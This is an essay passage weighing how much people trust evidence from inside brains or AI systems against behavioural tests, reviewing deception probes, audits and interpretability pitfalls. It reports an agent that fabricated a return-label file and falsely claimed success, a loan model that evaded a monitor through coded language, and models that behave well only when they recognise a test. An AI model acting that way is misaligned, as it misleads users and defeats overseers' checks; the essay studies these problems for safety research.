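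Even what psychologists call a large difference between groups can make a poor test. Suppose patients and healthy people differ on a brain measure by 0.8 standard deviations, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people will detect only about 32% of patients. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, which raises the probability that someone is a patient from 10% to 26%.

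McCutcheon and colleagues suggest that many psychiatric disorders may resemble a software problem in otherwise intact tissue, in which case there may be no equivalent of a tumour for a scan to find. They still see uses for imaging, which already helps drug developers check that a drug reaches its target in the brain and work out the dose. They expect it to be more useful for choosing treatments than for diagnosis.

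Sowerby and colleagues also think it is probably too early to use these brain tests in clinics, though their search ended in September 2023. The DSM-5, the current edition of the main US diagnostic manual, came out in 2013 with no brain-imaging criteria for any of its about 300 disorders.

Brain imaging may become part of psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposal to make biological markers, including brain imaging, one of four parts of an assessment. One candidate is a set of depression subtypes defined by fMRI, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). But the markers would be added as the evidence improves, and the association's paper says that they are not yet validated for routine use, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* reports.

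### How much of the preference is reasonable?

A layperson who knows that X-rays reveal broken bones might expect a brain recording to be more accurate than an eye tracker. This could excuse some of the general preference for brain tests, at least among participants who didn't believe that the tests were equal. But the expectation would be wrong for much of psychiatry, where no brain test is yet part of routine diagnosis. A better reason to prefer a brain test is wanting a different kind of evidence from what an interview provides. That reason requires participants to think about what a clinician already knows, though, and the experimenters asked them only to compare two tests.

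Neither reason excuses someone who accepts that the error rates are equal but still thinks the patient is more likely to have autism after the brain test than after the behavioural one. The reasons also don't justify the other conclusions that Berent and Platt's participants drew, such as that a disorder is inborn.

These reasons don't explain as well why Sandoboe and Berent found a stronger preference for the brain test when the trait was a thought. A second test with independent errors is as useful for sounds as for beliefs. Worries about faking should, if anything, strengthen the preference more for sounds, because sensitivity to noise is easier to fake. A person only has to look towards the noise, whereas faking trouble with other people's beliefs requires working out where someone with that trouble would expect Jane to look.

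A participant might more plausibly think that thoughts are harder than sensations to infer from behaviour. But that is a reason to prefer the brain test only if thoughts are easier to infer from brain activity than from behaviour, and reverse inference, from brain activity to mental state, should be especially difficult for a state as specific as a belief about Jane's belief. Vitacco and colleagues quote a similar warning, that links between the brain and behaviour become more speculative as the behaviour becomes more complex and specific.

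Two imaging results offer the participants little support, because neither compares thoughts with sensations, and predicting someone's score on a cognitive test is very different from detecting a particular thought. Marek and colleagues found stronger links between the brain and cognitive tests than between the brain and mental health questionnaires. In *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction*, scans predicted cognition but not mental health. However, that second sample included no people with psychiatric disorders, which left less variation in mental health to predict.

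Participants probably weren't reasoning from such results anyway, since people in Berent's related studies expected thoughts to show up in the brain *less* than sensations. A positive result might still have impressed them if they assumed that brain tests for thoughts rarely give false positives, but Poldrack's figures for language don't fit that assumption. Although Broca's area was inactive in most comparisons that involved language, it was active in enough of the comparisons without language to make its activity weak evidence of language processing.

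## Will people trust evidence from inside an AI system more than evidence from its behaviour?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people weigh an interpretability finding, which comes from an AI system's internal workings, against an equally informative behavioural evaluation, which comes from what the system does or says when tested. We can therefore only hypothesise, from research about brains, that people will favour the internal evidence. This is worth testing because researchers already use both kinds of evidence to find out whether AI systems deceive their users.

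### Two tests for a misleading report

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that use software tools) everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet from Amazon and forward the email with the return label to the user's friend. Forwarding failed because the label was unreadable. One agent reported this. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The agent that made up the label got the higher score for completing the task.

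The behavioural evaluation in this study is an audit by a language model, which receives the user's request, the agent's messages and a record of what the agent's tools did. The auditor checks the agent's claims against what the agent had already observed. If a tool returns an error at turn five, the auditor treats the agent as knowing about it only from turn six. An agent that fails still passes the audit if it admits the failure, but not if it covers it up.

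The internal evidence comes from probes. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that learns which patterns in the activations go with deceptive text. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe for false claims, one for concealment and one for evasive wording. Each probe scores every piece of the agent's text, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole transcript.

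The probes learned mainly from the auditor's verdicts, with artificial dialogues added for the rarer kinds of deception. Agreement with the audit therefore can't show that a probe is better than the audit. Brain tests for depression have the same limitation, because researchers check them against interviews.

The researchers also replayed the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of those of the agents that wrote the reports. This is like scanning the brain of someone reading a patient's diary instead of scanning the patient. The method can still work, but a layperson who hears that a probe found deception in a model's activations would probably assume the activations were the deceptive agent's.

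Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Zhang and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.979, which is close to perfect, but their probe caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts when the cut-off wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, and only 18.9% when it wrongly flagged 1%.

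Suppose 100 out of 10,000 reports are deceptive. The two cut-offs would give these results:

| Honest reports wrongly flagged | Deceptive reports caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged report is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The likelihood ratios are about 28 and 19, so an alarm is strong evidence at either cut-off. Most alarms would still be false because deception is rare in this example. An alarm is less trustworthy at the stricter cut-off, which is the reverse of what usually happens and means that honest transcripts were fairly common among those with the highest scores. This could be due to chance if the researchers had few deceptive transcripts.

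An audit can establish that a report was misleading, but not what the agent believed. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They ask the model a factual question, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020, several times without pressure and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then give it a reason to say something else, and count it as lying if it contradicts its earlier answer. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate gives the same wrong answer with or without pressure, so it isn't lying.

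This evaluation also relies on a language model to interpret the answers. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The remaining disagreement matters when comparing behavioural evaluations with probes.

### Findings from inside a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many small regions, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to look active by chance.

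*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false discoveries in AI. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained language model with random weights. A probe could still use the model's activations to tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. Different words produce different activations even in an untrained model, so the probe could use those differences to classify the sentences although the model had learned nothing about sentiment.

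More sophisticated methods have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is meant to break a model's activations down into "features" that a person can label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. On the more realistic of two versions of the data, three designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well.

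The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, but in some of them fixed important parts at random values. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, the partly random autoencoders should have scored much lower than the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did as well when researchers used the features to edit a model's output (0.73 compared with 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found something similar when the language model itself was random. These results show that high scores are weak evidence that the features are real, though they don't prove that the features are meaningless.

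Even experts can find an unfaithful explanation plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Neuroscience experts tend to rate explanations lower when they contain irrelevant neuroscience. It is unknown whether interpretability experts are equally critical.

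### Probes that learn the wrong thing

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect deceptive responses with 70–80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion parameters, and with over 90% accuracy in versions of these models trained to reason. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance.

But a probe can do well by learning something that merely accompanies deception in its training examples. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that learned from lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than a general sign of lying. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, the size at which Boxo and colleagues' probes failed, which makes the template explanation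 more likely.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a subtler version of this problem. Suppose a probe learns from examples in which a model answers honestly. When the model names the capital of France, "Paris" is both the true answer and the answer the task calls for, so the probe could learn to detect either one. If it learns to detect the answer the task calls for, it will label "Lyon" as true when the model is told to say "Lyon". Such a probe would do worse than guessing. The paper cites a score of 0.374 for prompted deception from earlier work, where 0.5 is chance.

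Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile when the material changed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, think part of the problem is that deception takes many forms. Their best single probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing a different probe for each kind of deception could have improved it by 0.108. But the developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

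A probe that works may still not show what a model is doing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that researchers can decode from a network and information that the network uses. The same distinction applies to brains. Researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of these parts predicts how the person will categorise the object. A probe could therefore detect "the label is unreadable" in an agent's activations even if that information didn't affect the agent's decision to make up a label.

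### What behaviour can hide

A more basic limitation of behavioural evidence is that different internal processes can produce the same output. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this is one reason cognitive scientists turned to brain imaging.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants.

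Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by being obviously sceptical and seeing what the dog does. Researchers can similarly change a language model's prompt and watch how its behaviour changes, so they can learn a good deal about its motives from behavioural evidence.

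That approach may fail if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which can make a prompt look like a test. They also left out obvious role-play, though Smith and colleagues argue that some of the benchmark's examples are still ambiguous. A model told to play a dishonest character may not be trying to deceive anyone.

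Behavioural evaluations can become less informative if deceptive AI models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that an evaluation has the same error rates as the imaginary clinic's tests. A flagged model then has a 47% chance of being deceptive. If half of the deceptive models recognise the evaluation and behave well, it flags only 40 of them instead of 80. The chance that a flagged model is deceptive falls to 31%, and the chance that a model which passes is deceptive rises from 2.4% to 6.9%.

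A probe that still caught 80 of the 100 would deserve more trust than the behavioural evaluation. This is the best argument for giving internal evidence extra weight, and Smith and colleagues note that many researchers make a version of it. They argue that a sufficiently capable schemer would be very hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour.

However, nobody knows how many such schemers a probe would catch. To measure that, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues say that these don't yet exist. A probe that detects models following an instruction to lie might miss one that deceives people strategically without being told to. Internal evidence would therefore be most useful in the situation where its error rates are least certain. A layperson who assumes that it is accurate there would understand why researchers want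 such evidence, but would be too confident that they already have it.

### A network is easier to study than a brain

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, switch parts off and rerun the same conversation as often as they like, which they could never do with a patient. They can also compare the network with a copy that has random weights, a control that neuroscience lacks. If a method also detects deception in the random copy, its finding in the trained network deserves less weight. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this check removes some false discoveries made with probes and makes many of the remaining effects look smaller.

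Because of these advantages, some reasons for doubting brain evidence apply less to AI. If switching off a feature stops an agent from making up labels, and switching off other features doesn't, that is much better evidence than a correlation. It may be entirely reasonable to trust such an experiment more than a single audit.

But even an intervention can mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers disabled parts of a language model and the remaining parts made up for some of the loss, so the effect was smaller than the disabled parts' real contribution. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region has the opposite problem. It exaggerates how much the bird's song depends on that region, because it also disturbs other regions. The bird can't sing properly during the silencing, but it recovers its song if researchers destroy the region permanently.

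Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning about AI in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. Researchers located layers of a language model that carry factual information, but changing those layers edited the facts less effectively than expected. Finding where something happens can give a false sense of understanding, much as a sentence about the frontal lobe can make a circular explanation seem complete.

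Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, calling the contrast between internal and behavioural evidence "at best, misleading". Researchers usually start from a behaviour that needs explaining, such as the invented return label. They then use the agent's behaviour in unusual cases to narrow down what might be happening inside it, and when they switch off a feature, they judge its role by how the behaviour changes.

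The argument is especially strong for deception. On the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means asserting what one doesn't believe. To detect lies, a probe therefore has to identify something like a belief. Williams and colleagues cite philosophers who argue that an internal state counts as a belief only if it influences behaviour in the right way, and researchers can't establish that without looking at behaviour.

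Behaviour also helps show whether a finding is alarming. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a method might label deceptive. The first makes a model hide from regulators that it can write malware, the second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it withhold a diagnosis from somebody with chest pain and tell them to get emergency care. Only the first is an obvious candidate for removal.

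A regulator may still receive one report about an agent's activations and another about its conduct, and will have to decide how far to rely on each. If she knows that the probe was trained using an audit, she should not treat the two reports as fully independent.

### Do explanations make people trust AI too much?

The closest experiments on human judgement are about explanations of AI systems. Several show that an explanation can lead people to trust a system more than it deserves, but none of them compares a probe of a system's internals with a behavioural evaluation.

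*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested 41 experts in the subject area of a black-box model that used race and gender. They saw different explanations of the model. They were unwilling to trust it when the explanation included race and gender, but explanations that left these out misled them into trusting it, despite a warning that the explanations weren't causal. The experts were right to care about race and gender, but they mistook the explanation for a complete account of the model.

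*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) comes closer to research on irrelevant neuroscience. Its crowdsourced participants saw explanations of a biased model with different amounts of extra material, such as statistics about the model's accuracy. As the title indicates, the extra material led to unjustified support for the model. Accuracy statistics are somewhat relevant to whether a model is useful, but they have no direct bearing on whether it is fair, just as mentioning a brain region has no bearing on whether an explanation is circular.

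*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations that seem to come from inside the system. Many language models write out a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, and people often take it for a record of how the model reached its conclusion, though it may not be. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

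The published accuracy figures imply that participants accepted these proportions of the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. The traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by only two. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a difference of two or even five points could easily be chance. When people saw no explanation, 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the highest share of any group. The researchers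 attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

Participants also considered the traces and their summaries the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model had reached its answer. One would expect the opposite if people were strongly drawn to whatever appears to come from inside an AI system. But a trace is text that anyone can read and find confusing, so it's a poor proxy for a probe result.

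People's own knowledge also matters. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before they answer, found that people's trust didn't always match the quality of the responses. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt confident about the topic. Few laypeople will feel confident about what activations mean, which could make them more likely to defer to a probe or less interested in it.

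### What the accounts predict about AI

The explanations for the appeal of brain evidence lead to different expectations about AI, but these are inferences that nobody has tested.

If people are drawn to evidence from a more basic level, they should prefer a probe to an audit for almost any AI system. This should hold for both a chatbot that hides a mistake and a camera that misreads road signs, because activations are a level below behaviour in both. However, Wilson and colleagues failed to reproduce this general preference in other sciences, which is a reason not to expect a strong one here.

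If Berent's dualist account is right, people should favour the probe mainly when they believe the system has thoughts. Someone who feels that the agent *knew* the label was unreadable and decided to cover it up may be relieved to learn that this decision corresponds to a pattern of numbers. People who see the agent as ordinary software have less reason to prefer the probe, because they have no immaterial mind to explain. The same person might therefore trust a probe more for a chatbot's beliefs than for a camera's sensitivity to glare.

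It is less certain that the discomfort in Berent's account would arise. People supposedly find it unsettling that a thought can move an arm, but an AI agent that sends an email doesn't visibly move anything. And if people think a computer program can't have immaterial thoughts, they may talk about what a chatbot "believes" without finding it mysterious.

If people value brain evidence because they believe the brain produces the mind, their trust in evidence from a probe inside an AI system will depend largely on how someone describes the probe. Few people have heard of activations, so a "linear classifier on the residual stream" may not impress them. But a company could call the same probe a brain scan of its AI, which would give it some of the appeal of neuroscience.

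Essentialism suggests that people will read an internal finding as a sign of a system's fixed nature. People who hear that an audit caught an agent making up a label may conclude that it made a bad choice under pressure. If they hear instead that a probe found deception in its activations, they may conclude that the agent is deceptive and will remain so after retraining. Berent and Platt's participants drew a similar conclusion about disorders that a brain test revealed.

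The inference would be as mistaken about a network as it is about people, because a network's behaviour depends on its internal workings whether or not anyone has looked at them. An internal finding can even make a trait easier to change. Ren and colleagues made models somewhat more honest by altering their internal representations. Laypeople might understand this, just as mock jurors thought a psychopath more treatable after hearing about his brain. But people may apply essentialist intuitions only to living things, in which case a probe would have no such effect.

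People may instead find a behavioural audit more convincing than a probe, because its evidence is easier to understand. Anyone can see what is wrong with a text file that an AI has made and given the filename of a return label, whereas a high score from a probe means little without an explanation.

### How to test it

Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for autism tests. One group would read about a probe of an AI agent's activations, and the other about an audit of the agent's messages and actions. Both groups would learn that their test flagged 80 of 100 deceptive reports and 90 of 900 honest ones. They would then estimate the chance that a newly flagged report was deceptive.

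The right answer is 47% in both groups. Many people would get it wrong, but a higher average estimate in the probe group would show that people give internal evidence too much weight.

The audit in this experiment would have to be imperfect. It could, for instance, check the agent's messages for inconsistencies. If the audit had a complete record of what the agent did, participants might sensibly reason that the record settles whether the report was false, whatever error rates the experimenter gives.

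Researchers could even use real tests, because they can adjust a probe's cut-off and generate as many transcripts as they need. They could select 1,000 transcripts on which a probe and an audit make the same number of each kind of error, then show participants a series of past cases, giving the correct answer after each. Participants would then learn how accurate each test is from experience rather than from the experimenter's description.

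To distinguish between the accounts, the experiment should vary what the test detects. Half of each group could judge whether the agent concealed something it knew, and the other half whether its image software is oversensitive to glare. If people generally prefer lower-level evidence, their estimates would be higher for the probe in both cases. Berent's account predicts a larger effect for concealment, especially among participants who say that the agent has beliefs. The researchers should ask about beliefs only at the end, so that the question doesn't prompt participants to think of the agent as having a mind.

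A third test could measure the computer chips' electrical power use, with the same error rates. Power use is at a lower level than activations, but it doesn't sound much like thinking. If people simply prefer lower-level evidence, they should trust this test at least as much as the probe, but if they want to see where the thinking happens, they should trust the probe more.

To test essentialism, the experimenters could adapt Berent and Platt's story of the identical twins. Participants would read about two exact copies of an AI model, one that fails a test based on a probe and one that fails a matched behavioural test. They would say whether each copy's dishonesty was there from the start, whether retraining could remove it, and whether the developer's next model is likely to have it too. Since the copies have identical weights, any difference in the answers would come from the kind of test.

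The experiment would need about 3,200 people, 800 in each of four groups, to detect that the gap between the probe and the audit is 0.2 standard deviations larger for concealment than for glare. Researchers could use fewer people if each person judged both traits, but participants might then notice the comparison and guess what the experiment is about.
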